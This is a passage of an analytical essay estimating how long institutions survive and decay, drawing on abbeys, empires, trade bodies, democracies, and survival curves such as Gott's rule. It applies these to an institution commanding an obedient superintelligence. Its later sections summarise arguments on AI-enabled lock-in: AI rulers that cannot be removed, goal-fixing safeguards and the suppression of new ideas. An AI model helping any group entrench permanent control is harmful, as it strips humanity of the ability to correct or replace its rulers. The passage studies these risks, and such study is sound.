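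An institution that commanded a superintelligence would be worth more to a usurper than any body in these lists, so it could not rely on being overlooked. It might not need a state's protection if the AI could defeat every outside attacker, but insiders could still take over the institution.

Good internal rules may help with that danger, and the abbeys are the best evidence that they do. The monks elected their abbot and voted on important business, such as buying another property. A candidate lived in the abbey for some months, then spent a year on probation and three more under temporary vows, and needed the community's approval to become a full member. Rost and colleagues credit these rules and the monks' shared values for how long the abbeys lasted. *Monastic Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) contrasts this approach with the public-sector reforms of its time.

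The numbers give this argument some support. At the abbeys' rate of internal failure, 75% would last 500 years if nothing else closed them. An institution commanding a superintelligence would have the same odds if the superintelligence removed every outside threat and the institution governed itself as well as an abbey did.

There are two reasons to expect worse. First, the study has no proper comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of land, local support or religious demand. The closest it has is a list of 17 abbeys that became collegiate churches, with private property and looser discipline. These lasted 340 years on average after the change, so strict rules were not necessary for a long life. Second, a corrupt commander of a superintelligence could gain control of everyone else, which is far more than the life of luxury a corrupt abbot could gain.

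Outsiders also supervised the abbeys. In the modern system, delegates from other abbeys visit every four or five years to inspect the accounts, interview the monks and look for abuses of authority. Rost and colleagues consider such visits important because an abbot and his monks sometimes enriched themselves together, which no internal vote could stop. An abbey also answers to church courts and ultimately to the pope. An institution in command of a superintelligence would have no such authority above it unless its founders gave outside inspectors some power over the AI, for example by having the AI refuse major orders until the inspectors had reported.

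## How fast institutions decay before they end

In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. British troops took Delhi in 1803, and he spent the rest of his reign as the company's pensioner. The dynasty kept its title until 1857, so a list of dynasties would show the Mughals lasting 331 years, though they governed an empire for only about two-thirds of that time.

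An institution decays when it loses control, capacity or its original purpose while still formally existing. Most lists of lifespans count decayed years as survival, so they overstate success. For a plan built on an obedient superintelligence, those years could be worse than the institution's end, because a decayed institution could still give orders as the rightful commander and the AI would obey them.

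### What to measure

The simplest measure of decay is territory, which historians can trace on maps. Revenue is a better measure of what a government could do, but few premodern accounts survive, so historians often look at coins instead. A ruler who was short of money could stretch his silver by adding copper. Roman silver coins were almost pure under Augustus, about half silver soon after the year 200, and less than 5% silver around 270.

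Researchers can count a modern organisation's activities, such as meetings, decisions and loans. Fidelity to the founding purpose is the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide what the purpose was and whether a change was a betrayal or a sensible update.

An institution can decline on one measure while doing well on another, and it can recover. When Rome's silver coins were most debased, a breakaway state held Gaul and Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom held much of the east. The emperor Aurelian had retaken both regions by 274, and the western half of the empire lasted another two centuries. In the early fourth century Constantine introduced a gold coin that kept its value for about 700 years. Anyone judging the empire by its silver in 270 would have expected it to end much sooner.

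### Empires that shrank and empires that did not

Ciliberti estimated the size of the 168 empires by counting how many of today's countries each one held at a given time. To compare long-lived empires with short-lived ones, the study rescaled each empire's age to run from 0 at its foundation to 1 at its end, and averaged the sizes. The average empire starts at about two-thirds of its maximum size, grows for the first 80% of its life and shrinks over the last 20%. Even at the end it is about as large as its lifetime average.

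Almost all of the shrinking comes from empires that lasted longer than about 300 years. The others typically grew to 50% above their starting size and stayed there until they fell. An empire that lasted 500 years would thus have been in visible decline for its last century. But most empires end before about 300 years, so a planner who watched only territory would usually see no sign that the end was near.

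The curve also can't be used to forecast an empire's end, because nobody knows that the last fifth of its life has begun until the empire has ended. Counting modern countries is a coarse way to measure an empire's size. A Chinese dynasty could lose half its provinces without changing the count, while losing the Balkans would lower an empire's count by several countries.

The way historians date an empire's end could also produce part of the pattern. Resilience points out that Constantinople fell to crusaders in 1204 as well as to the Ottomans in 1453. If the Byzantine Empire ended in 1204, it had a shorter life and still held a good deal of land at its end. Choosing 1453 adds 249 years, and for most of them the empire was a shrinking remnant. Long lives and late shrinkage may therefore go together partly because historians kept counting some remnants and not others.

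### International organisations that meet and achieve little

*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) tracked 70 international economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. An organisation counted as dead in any year when the standard yearbook left it out or described it as inactive. To count as alive, it had to meet at least once that year, and its members had to trade with one another at least as much as a statistical model predicted. The model used the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared border, language or colonial past. Organisations that met but whose members traded less than predicted counted as "zombies".

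Across all years, about 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. A count of surviving organisations would have included 90% of them, but about two in five of those were making little progress towards their founding goal.

The trade test is crude, because a war between members can cut trade however good the organisation's staff are, and it does not measure success at anything else. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, did little for trade, but it is active in a way its founders did not intend. It turned to security in 1990, when it intervened in Liberia's civil war, and many people now consider its peacekeeping system the best in Africa.

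Gray found that organisations were more likely to remain active if their officials had real authority and worked in a city where capable people wanted to live. The Caribbean Community put its headquarters in Georgetown when Guyana was about as prosperous as its neighbours. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere and crime in the capital rose, which the organisation's founders could hardly have foreseen. The organisation struggled to fill its senior posts, even though its charter had not changed.

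Some stagnant organisations recover. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, compares an organisation's meetings and output with its own past, and adds change to the three existing conditions of life, stagnation and decline. By this standard, the World Bank was stagnant in the 1950s. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, had largely taken over the Bank's original job of financing reconstruction, and the Bank lent for a narrow range of projects. In the 1960s its president, George Woods, turned it towards economic research and the needs of newly independent countries. The organisation that had coordinated Marshall aid kept meeting after the money ran out, until its members turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 1961. Gray argues that a dormant organisation can be worth keeping because it preserves legal authority and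 experience at low cost.

Both organisations recovered by finding a new purpose, which was harmless for a lender and a forum for economic policy. If the same happened to a council meant to command a superintelligence only until humanity had voted, it would count as recovered because it was active, but it would no longer serve the purpose its founders gave it.

### Democracies that kept their constitutions

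The V-Dem project asks thousands of scholars to score how democratic each country is. Using these scores, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries where democracy was declining in 2025. A country is counted once small yearly losses add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those 28 (54%) have since become autocracies.

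The project does not record how many of the 15 kept their constitutions. India has kept the one that came into force in 1950. Hungary replaced its constitution in 2011, but lawfully. The wider list of 44 also includes Burkina Faso, where soldiers seized power. A more direct measure is whether members of the government respect the constitution. The score for this fell substantially in 28 countries between 2015 and 2025, some of which were already autocracies.

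The United States shows how much can change under a fixed text. Its constitution was last amended in 1992, and Nord and colleagues found the country's elections largely unaffected in 2025. But the score for how well Congress constrains the president fell by a third that year, to its lowest level in more than a century. A list of constitutions would not record this decline. Most recent declines have taken about a decade to go as deep as the American one, which is still far less time than the last fifth of a long-lived empire's existence.

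The 54% figure covers only declines that were still under way, so it leaves out democracies that had already recovered and makes breakdown look more common than it is. On the other hand, eight of the 13 countries that were still democracies had joined the list within the past two years, and some of them may yet break down. The scores also depend on judgement, and experts who keep hearing about a worldwide decline may mark their own countries more harshly.

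### Slower recovery from each shock

An institution can become fragile before it loses territory, activity or democratic standing. One possible sign is that it takes longer to recover from each shock, which researchers call critical slowing down.

Suppose that a fraction φ of any disturbance is still present a year later. If φ is 0.5, half of the disturbance is gone after one year. If φ is 0.9, that takes 6.6 years. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, so the fluctuations grow. Their variance is proportional to

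1/(1 − φ²),

which is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. Researchers therefore look for two signs in a long series of data. Each year's departure from the trend should increasingly resemble the previous year's (rising autocorrelation), and the departures should get larger (rising variance).

In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) looked for these signs among the Pueblo maize farmers of the American south-west. Tree rings in the beams of excavated buildings show when each tree was felled, which gives a yearly record of construction for about 800 years. In that time these societies went through five upheavals in which people abandoned settlements, building styles and ways of life. Autocorrelation rose for decades before four of the five. The team compared the record with 1,000 randomised versions of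 each series and put the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at 0.4%.

Bad harvests alone do not explain the upheavals, since earlier years had been just as poor for maize without any upheaval. The team suggests that people were growing less attached to the existing order. In its model, people judge how serious their problems are but also tend to agree with their neighbours, so opinion hardly moves as conditions worsen until nearly everybody changes their mind at once. An institution commanding a superintelligence could likewise seem to have solid support until shortly before losing it.

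The exception was the largest upheaval, in the late thirteenth century, when the remaining farmers left the northern part of the region. It came during a severe climatic downturn, and no clear slowing preceded it. The data series for this period is short, so the test could have missed a signal, but the team thinks outside pressures were the main cause.

The study of Pueblo societies found that recovery from crises slowed within each period, but that autocorrelation was low again at the start of the next, a sign that resilience had returned. It returned only after people had given up much of the old order. This differs from the account in *Resilience*, which reports that the societies recovered more slowly from each crisis than from the one before.

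The evidence from Neolithic Europe is similar but less precise. Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016), in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates for each period. In seven of nine regions, both autocorrelation and variance rose before the population collapsed. Simulations suggested that sampling gaps and dating errors were unlikely to have produced the pattern.

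Both studies examined the periods before collapses that archaeologists already knew about, so they cannot show how often the same signs appear without a collapse. Shocks may also strengthen a society. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* finds that populations that survived downturns became more resilient, perhaps because people learned from the experience and passed the lessons on. This finding is compatible with the other two studies if a population can adapt over many centuries while particular social orders form and collapse.

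The method also needs a lot of data. For most of the Pueblo periods, the team calculated autocorrelation in 60-year windows. A new council could record how long it took to clear its backlog or fill its vacancies after each crisis, but it might need two generations of records to detect a meaningful trend.

### A model with three states

A simple model combines decay with the survival curves in the earlier sections. In the model, an institution is sound, decayed or ended. Each year, a sound institution has a 1 in 100 chance of decaying, a decayed one has a 1 in 50 chance of being repaired, and either has a 1 in 300 chance of ending. These rates are illustrative.

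After 300 years, exp(−1), or 37%, of institutions still exist. If d is the decay rate and r the repair rate, the share of those survivors that are sound at age t is

r/(r + d) + d/(r + d) × exp(−(r + d)t).

The second term almost vanishes within about a century, which leaves r/(r + d), or two-thirds. Two-thirds of 37% is about 25%, so about one institution in four still exists and is sound after 300 years. Without repair, an institution is sound at that point only if it has neither ended nor decayed in any of those years, and the chance of that is exp(−4), or about 2%.

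| Rates | Still exist after 300 years | Exist and are sound |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 37% | 25% |
| Decay twice as likely (1/50) | 37% | 18% |
| Repair four times less likely (1/200) | 37% | 13% |
| No repair | 37% | 2% |
| Decayed institutions end three times as fast (1/100) | 22% | 16% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the first, because a decayed institution should be easier to bring down.

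The ending rate has the best support, since it is close to the one Ciliberti found for empires. The decay rate is much less certain. Nord and colleagues report 105 episodes of democratic decline in the past 25 years, which is more than 2% a year across about 180 countries. The long-lived empires started to shrink only after several centuries, which suggests a rate well below 1%. The decay rate of 1 in 100 lies between these two estimates, but the estimates measure different things.

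The evidence is weakest for the repair rate, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. Eleven countries left V-Dem's list of declining countries in the latest update, but only four of them were recovering, and two of those four had been autocracies to begin with. Of the organisations in Gray's data that still existed, 58% were alive, compared with two-thirds in the model. All of them counted as alive when they were founded, so under the model's assumptions their repair rate was at most about 1.4 times their decay rate. The model sets it at twice the decay rate. Even 1.4 may be too high, since the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, went from zombie to alive in the data after its first full meeting in 18 years.

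These recoveries also depended on people whom the decayed institution could not stop, such as voters, courts and member governments. A decayed institution with an obedient superintelligence might be able to stop all of them, in which case the row that assumes no repair would apply.

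## Correcting the record and projecting it over centuries

The three-state model above uses an ending rate of 1 in 300 a year, estimated from a list of 168 empires. Such a rate can be misleading because the list may omit cases or give the wrong dates. Even if the list is perfect, several curves may fit it and give different forecasts for the next thousand years.

### Biases in the lists

Short-lived polities are the most likely to be missing from historical data, which makes states look more durable than they were. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, gives three reasons. A state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may treat it as an uprising or revolutionary period, as they could with England's eleven-year Commonwealth. And the Seshat databank mostly recorded data at 100-year intervals,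 so a state that rose and fell within one interval appears only if a researcher deliberately added it.

Wand asked whether such gaps alone could produce the rise in risk over the first two centuries that Scheffer and colleagues found. In Wand's model, states have the same risk of ending at every age, but a state that lasted t years gets into the dataset with probability

1 − exp(−t/L),

where a larger L means that more short-lived states go missing. This model fitted the MOROS data almost as well as the ageing model did. The two differed by about 1.1 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, and a difference that small means little. The fit to Seshat was slightly worse but still reasonable. Wand does not claim that the ageing is false, only that gaps in the record could look much the same.

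The gaps could also distort the averages considerably. Suppose lifespans are memoryless with a mean of 200 years and L is 100, so a state lasting 20 years has an 18% chance of being listed. The listed states would have a mean lifespan of 267 years, and about 53% of them would have lasted at least 200 years, compared with 37% of all states.

Choosing institutions because they lasted biases estimates in the same direction. Kaufman's list of US agencies that existed in 1923 gave a hazard about a twelfth of the one Lewis found by following new agencies from their creation. Any list of institutions that exist on a given date has this bias. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000), a physicist's critique of a forecasting rule discussed below, shows how strong the bias is. An institution's chance of existing at a random moment is proportional to its total lifespan. If founders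 create equal numbers of councils that last 50 years and councils that last 500, ten of every eleven councils in existence will be ones that last 500. If lifespans are memoryless, the institutions that exist at a random moment will last twice as long, on average, as all those ever founded.

Leaving out unfinished lifespans has the opposite effect (see the first section), and the error can be large. Suppose 100 institutions start in the same year, each with a constant hazard of 1% a year and therefore a mean lifespan of 100 years. If a study stops 30 years later, about 26 of them will have ended, at an average age of only 14. Dividing those 26 endings by the roughly 2,600 years of observation across all 100 institutions gives the true hazard of 1% a year.

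*Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) still makes this mistake. It maps how long countries stayed close to one combination of political features, but leaves out every period that had not ended when the data stopped. Its averages therefore understate how long these periods last in the most stable countries.

Uncertain dates can raise or lower an average. A polity that grew up inside a larger empire, for example, may have no clear first year. Random errors have little effect on long projections. If every start and end date were wrong by about 25 years, the standard deviation of memoryless lifespans with a mean of 298 years would rise only from 298 to 300. The errors matter more for short-lived institutions, many of which lasted less than 25 years. They therefore make it harder to distinguish Wand's explanation from real ageing,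 because the evidence for doing so comes from those early ages.

When states fall at around the same time, a forecast based on how long they lasted looks more certain than it is. Kemp notes that scholars use 1177 BCE as a rough date for the collapse of a network of Bronze Age states. Ciliberti suggests that large empires tend to fall to rare outside events, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, and these can strike several neighbours at once.

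If all 168 of Ciliberti's empires ended independently, the 95% range for the true mean would be about 256 to 347 years, and between 14% and 24% of empires would reach 500 years. If the ends were so clustered that they carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the range for the share reaching 500 years would widen to between 10% and 29%.

Waves of regime change also make an estimate depend on the period it comes from. Uhlig and colleagues found that from 1900 to 1930 there was a zone of stability midway between democracy and autocracy, which included colonies and monarchies. It had disappeared by the middle of the century. From 1960 to 1990, the most autocratic countries stayed that way for up to twice as long as in earlier decades. A planner with only the data from 1900 to 1930 might have thought a monarchy the safest choice of commander.

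### Two curves with the same median

Even after these corrections, the choice of curve has a large effect on a long forecast. The table compares a memoryless curve with a mean of 298 years, Ciliberti's figure, with the heavy-tailed curve

S(t) = 210/(210 + t).

Their medians are almost the same, at 207 and 210 years.

| Age | Memoryless | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 71% | 68% |
| 200 years | 51% | 51% |
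| 300 years | 37% | 41% |
| 500 years | 19% | 30% |
| 1,000 years | 3.5% | 17% |
| 2,000 years | 0.1% | 10% |

The heavy-tailed and memoryless curves stay within 5 percentage points of each other for the first 300 years, but at 1,000 years the heavy-tailed curve gives five times the chance of survival. Its yearly hazard falls from 0.48% for a new institution to 0.14% for one that is 500 years old, while the memoryless curve's hazard stays at 0.34%.

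Ciliberti's list of 168 empires is long enough to help choose between the memoryless and heavy-tailed curves. The memoryless curve predicts that about six of these empires would last more than 1,000 years, and the heavy-tailed curve predicts 29. About five did. This heavy-tailed curve therefore fits empires poorly, although one with a milder tail might not.

Shorter records don't allow this check. A study of states founded since 1816 would cover only ages at which these two curves differ by at most about 4 points, so it would need several hundred cases to tell them apart. It could provide good evidence about a 200-year plan but almost none about a 1,000-year one.

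### A mixture of fragile and robust institutions

Earlier sections noted that pooling unlike institutions can make the hazard fall with age even if none of them changes. The effect on a long forecast can be large. Suppose that 90% of new institutions are fragile, with a mean life of 100 years, and 10% are robust, with a mean life of 2,000. Each has a constant hazard. The share that reaches age t is

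S(t) = 0.9 exp(−t/100) + 0.1 exp(−t/2,000).

Only 8.4% of the institutions reach 500 years, but 72% of those go on to reach 1,000. The average hazard falls from 0.9% a year among new institutions to 0.12% among those that are 500 years old, because nearly all the fragile ones have gone by then and 93% of the survivors are robust. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, calls this process winnowing.

The mean lifespan in this mixture is 290 years, close to the figure for empires, but half of the institutions end within about 80 years. A planner who knew only the mean and assumed a constant hazard would expect 50% to last two centuries, when only 21% do.

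The heavy-tailed curve in the table can arise in the same way. Dorsch's blog post *The Lindy Effect*, which has the same title as Ord's paper, describes a standard model in which each thing has a constant hazard that differs from one thing to another. If the hazards follow an exponential distribution, in which low hazards are more common than high ones, and their average is 1/210 a year, the model gives exactly 210/(210 + t).

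Ord shows that winnowing can even hide ageing. Suppose every institution's hazard rises in proportion to its age, or to a fixed power of its age, but at a much lower level for some than for others. If those levels are spread evenly down to zero, older survivors still have better prospects than younger ones. The effect disappears if each hazard grows exponentially, as it does in human old age.

Founders would like to know in advance which kind of institution they are creating. Ord points out that one could distinguish winnowing from real strengthening by inspecting each object closely or experimenting on it repeatedly. Founders can't run repeated experiments on a world council, so they have to look for signs that robust institutions shared.

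Suppose a safeguard appears in the charters of 60% of robust institutions and 20% of fragile ones. In the mixture above, an institution with that safeguard has a 25% chance of being robust, up from 10%, and a 20% chance of lasting 500 years, up from 8.4%. A safeguard would have to be nine times as common among robust institutions as among fragile ones to raise the chance of being robust to 50%.

Earlier sections described some signs of this kind, such as a constitution that is easy to amend or a clear rule of succession. But a founder who copies these features may not get the durability that accompanied them elsewhere. Primogeniture, for example, may have done well partly because secure kings introduced it, and copying the rule would not give a founder their security. Wealth at stake, powerful neighbours and the character of the first few leaders also affect which kind an institution turns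 out to be. Founders control these much less than they control a charter, so they can improve the odds but cannot know in advance which kind they have founded.

The same mathematics applies to a single institution whose hazard is unknown. In the earlier estimates, about 0.54% of states ended each year before 1945 and 0.06% each year since. If a forecaster thinks either rate is equally likely to hold for the next 500 years, a state's chance of survival is the average of 7% and 74%, or 40%. Using the average hazard of 0.3% would give 22%. The higher figure is correct on those assumptions, but most of it comes from the possibility that the low rate since 1945 will last for centuries.

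### Gott's rule

Sometimes a forecaster knows an institution's age and nothing else of use. In 1993 J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, published a rule for such cases. If something has lasted t years, its chance of lasting at least Y more is

t/(t + Y).

Gott assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in an institution's life. An institution that is t years old will last at least Y more years only if the observer has arrived in the first t/(t + Y) of its lifespan, and the probability of that is t/(t + Y). By this rule, a ten-year-old council has a 10/1,010 chance, or about 1%, of lasting another 1,000 years, and a 95% chance of lasting between three more months and 390 more years.

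Gott first used this reasoning in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He calculated a 50% chance that it would stand for between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. He later tested the rule on the 313 national leaders in power on the day the 1993 article appeared. According to Ord, 94% left office within the rule's 95% ranges, assuming that none of the few still in power in 2016 stays on past the age of 100.

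That test is weaker than it looks, because a range whose upper end is 1,521 times its lower end is hard to miss. Caves told Physics World that anyone could have had the same success by choosing such long times. Ord adds that across a whole population the rule is right about as often as its stated confidence level implies, whatever the pattern of lifespans. If we guessed that everybody alive would live as long again as they already had, about half of the guesses would be too low and half too high, but nearly all the guesses for children would be too low and nearly all those for the old too high. A good score across 313 leaders is therefore weak evidence about a leader, or a council, of a particular age.

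Caves's main objection is that the assumption of a random moment stops helping once the observer knows the age. Learning that an institution is t years old rules out every lifespan shorter than t and does nothing else. Its chance of lasting Y more years is then

S(t + Y)/S(t),

and everything depends on the survival curve that the forecaster believed in beforehand. In the follow-up, Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that this equals Gott's formula only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t. That curve suits a thing with no natural time scale. Human institutions do have such scales, because the people who run them and feel loyal to them change about once a generation.

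Caves's example is the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of surviving another 123 years and a 20% chance of surviving another 492. If the hazard is constant and the mean lifetime is 60 years, roughly that of a human, the chances are 13% and 0.03%. A compromise, in which the hazard falls with age but more slowly than under Gott's rule, gives 31% and 3%.

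In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six pet dogs, all more than ten years old, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott replied, "I don't do bets", and said that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the full list of 24. By 2008 all six had died without reaching twice their 1999 age.

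Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend a more modest version of Gott's rule. They point out that Gott meant it for cases without data on lifespans and accepted that such data, which everybody has for dogs, should override it. They also answer the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that without data one should make no prediction at all. Most people who knew nothing about geysers would be more surprised to see one stop if it had been shooting for years than if it had been shooting for minutes, which suggests that age alone carries some information. Even where data exist, as with marriages, greater age can point to a longer future, though not by the amount in Gott's formula.

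Other philosophers have been less sure. In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a contributor to the academic blog Crooked Timber distrusted attempts to get precise probabilities from so little data. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), Monton and Roush called the argument self-refuting, but in a 2005 note Monton said it was mostly right when no other information was available.

Both sides would reject using the formula on the day an institution is founded. A wedding guest should not predict that a one-minute-old marriage will end within 39 minutes, because the guest came specifically to see it begin. Founders are in the same position, and at t = 0 the formula would give their institution no chance of lasting any time.

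The starting date can also decide the answer. If the US government took command of a superintelligence in 2026, its age would be 237 years counted from 1789 but zero counted from the day it took command. The first age gives a 19% chance of another 1,000 years, but using that age is right only if taking command would leave the government's risks largely unchanged.

### The Lindy effect

Gott's rule is one version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen that featured in a story about predicting comedians' careers. The writer Nassim Taleb later presented it as a sign that some things become more robust by surviving shocks, but the same tendency can appear even if nothing becomes more robust, because fragile things tend to fail first.

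Ord separates several versions of the Lindy effect that people often confuse and that give very different odds for a young institution. If the median remaining life always equals the present age, survival falls as 1/t. This is Gott's rule, and it gives a ten-year-old council a 1% chance of lasting another 1,000 years. In Mandelbrot's version, the mean remaining life equals the present age, so survival falls as 1/t² and the council's chance is about 1 in 10,000. Taleb has also suggested that a thing's strength may drift up and down at random until it hits a fatal minimum, in which case survival falls as 1/√t and the chance is 10%.

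Pierre-Simon Laplace's much older rule of succession gives nearly the same results as Gott's. Laplace initially treated every possible chance of failure per trial, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. With one trial a year, an institution that has survived ten years has an 11/1,011 chance of surviving another 1,000, or 1.1%. But this assumption gives a new institution a 50% chance of failing in its first year. States and even constitutions have done far better than that, so anyone who knows their record should expect better odds than the rule gives.

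Ord also shows that the Lindy effect fades if no institution's hazard can fall below some minimum. In the mixture above, the minimum is 1 in 2,000 a year, so an institution that has lasted 1,000 years and one that has lasted 2,000 both have a 78% chance of lasting another 500. Ord also warns against relying on the far end of a heavy tail, where there are no data and some new cause may cut lifetimes short. A forecast that a ten-year-old body will last another 1,000 years, a hundred times its present age, relies on that part of the tail.

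The next table applies the four main projections to a young institution and a very old one.

| Projection | Age 10, 200 more years | Age 10, 1,000 more years | Age 1,000, 1,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, mean 298 years | 51% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Heavy tail, 210/(210 + t) | 52% | 18% | 55% |
| Mixture of fragile and robust | 22% | 7% | 61% |
| Gott's rule | 5% | 1% | 50% |

Every projection except the memoryless one gives the very old institution about even odds or better of surviving. This may be why people find the papacy or Japan's imperial house reassuring models. But those odds are for institutions that have already outlasted most others, so they don't apply to a new council.

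For a plan with a 200-year term, Gott's rule probably underestimates the commanding institution's chance of survival if the institution resembles a state, since about half of the states and empires on the main lists lasted that long. The rule overestimates that chance if the institution resembles an international organisation or a written constitution, for which the earlier estimates were 2% and 0.07% respectively. The choice of reference class therefore matters more over 200 years than the choice between the first two curves in the table. Over 1,000 years both choices matter, and even the most favourable of the four projections gives a young institution less than a one-in-five chance of surviving.

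## Causes of ending that a superintelligence could remove

All four projections assume that institutions will keep ending from the same causes, at similar rates, as in the past. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could make this assumption false. They discuss four reasons governments have fallen or changed course: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. They see a remedy for each, and conclude that past instability is only weak evidence of how stable institutions built on advanced AI would be.

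Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but not a superintelligence. It also has two main conditions. Somebody must have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue the goals the institution gives them, and the institution must have uncontested military and economic dominance. A plan for an obedient superintelligence assumes something like the first condition but may not include the second.

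Finnveden and colleagues claim that a very stable institution is feasible, not that one is likely. They are confident that computers could preserve detailed goals without loss and that a dominant institution could fend off threats. They cannot rule out every source of drift, so they are less sure that AI systems would acquire the right goals and keep them. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could choose to stop changing altogether. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that one could last even a trillion years.

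The economist Bryan Caplan guessed on Econlib (2008) that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. His estimate is not specific to AI. Because the 5% covers both emerging and lasting, the chance that such a government would last once it existed must be higher. If it had a 20% chance of emerging, for example, it would have a 25% chance of lasting, about seven times the chance the memoryless curve gives an average empire.

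### Foreign intervention

The Aztec Empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it, and the Reich that Hitler intended to last a thousand years lasted 12. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost completely given up guns during its long isolation, but its government rearmed after a US fleet arrived in 1853.

A world government, or something close to one, would face no threat from foreign armies because there would be no outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues say that such a government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. They also say that the technology to run one has not existed for long, so the absence of a world government until now is little evidence against its feasibility.

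This premise is convincing for an institution that already rules the world, but not for one that is still trying to. A national government that commanded a superintelligence while its rivals were building their own would still have foreign enemies.

The benefit of removing conquest also depends on the period used for the base rate. It could be large at the pre-1945 rate of state death, but at the much lower rate since 1945, most states would last 200 years anyway.

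### Ageing and death

When a leader dies, the successor may want something different. Caplan argues that this was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In extracts from his work on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese lead fairly normal lives and moved towards a market economy.

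Caplan argues that totalitarian rulers face a dilemma. They need successors who share their beliefs, so they want to shield them from foreign influence. But a state that isolates its future leaders falls behind its rivals, and leaders who see richer and happier countries lose faith in their own system. A world government would escape this dilemma because its leaders would have no other country to compare it with.

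Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* adds that revolutions bring violent true believers to power, while stable regimes attract cautious opportunists. If so, a cure for ageing would keep the most fanatical generation in office. It would also keep well-meaning founders from being replaced by successors who might care more about their own careers.

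But neither Stalin's death nor Mao's brought down his regime. Communists ruled the Soviet Union for another 38 years and still rule China. *When Dictators Die* (2016) finds that most changes of leader create an opening for regime change, but that a death in office usually does not. A cure for ageing would therefore do more for a planner who fears that successors will abandon the founders' purpose than for one who fears an overthrow.

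Ending ageing might not even keep individual rulers in power for much longer. *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview with Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had fitted a Cox model to data on political leaders, to estimate how much factors such as age multiply the yearly risk of losing power. He found that without ageing, the average dictator, who rules for 12 years or more, would rule for only about four years longer. He thought this was because few dictators die of natural causes and most are removed by the people around them.

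Caplan estimated an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia in 2018. Over the 65 years since Stalin's death, that implies a hazard of 0.34% a year, about the same as for an average empire. If ageless dictators ruled for 16 years on average and had a constant hazard, only 1.7% would last another 65 years.

Stalin was not an average dictator, however. Sandberg found that the risk of losing power is high at first and falls as a ruler gets rid of his competitors, and by 1953 Stalin had been doing that for decades. The average is also a poor guide to the few rulers who matter most for lock-in. If one dictator in 250 ruled for an extra 1,000 years and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be only four years. Data on past leaders could not reveal such rare cases, because all of those leaders aged.

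The estimate may also be out of date. Nyrup's *The Case Against Eternal Life* finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Old age probably threatens today's dictators more than it did those of 1950, so a cure for ageing would add more years to their rule now.

The other remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is to put AI systems in charge, since they do not age. They would also survive accidents and assassinations if copies were kept in many places. This is much stronger than a cure for human ageing, but it takes decisions away from people.

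### New technologies and new values

New technologies can change which values prevail. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such changes to end once no major technologies are left to invent. These changes could end much sooner under a dominant institution. New values often win because the groups that hold them grow faster or fight better, and no invention is likely to give a powerless group enough of an advantage to defeat an institution with any number of loyal AI systems.

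The AI systems would also have to keep their own goals from changing. Storing many copies of the goals protects them from damage, but an AI might still interpret them differently as it learns about the world. The proposed safeguards are to reset the systems often to a tested state, have copies of the AI with less exposure to new information supervise those with more, and put difficult questions to several fresh copies and take a majority vote.

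Voting works very well against random errors. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a question, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if the same argument misleads every copy, voting doesn't help. The fallback is to keep the systems away from any such argument, if necessary by stopping progress in philosophy or even in technology.

That fallback would probably keep an AI's goals fixed, though it would also preserve the founders' mistakes. The dominance argument is less complete. It explains why outsiders with new values could not defeat the institution, but insiders can also change their values, because they hear a good argument or grow up in a different generation. The institution could shield its AI systems from dangerous ideas much more easily than it could shield its human rulers.

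### Internal rebellion

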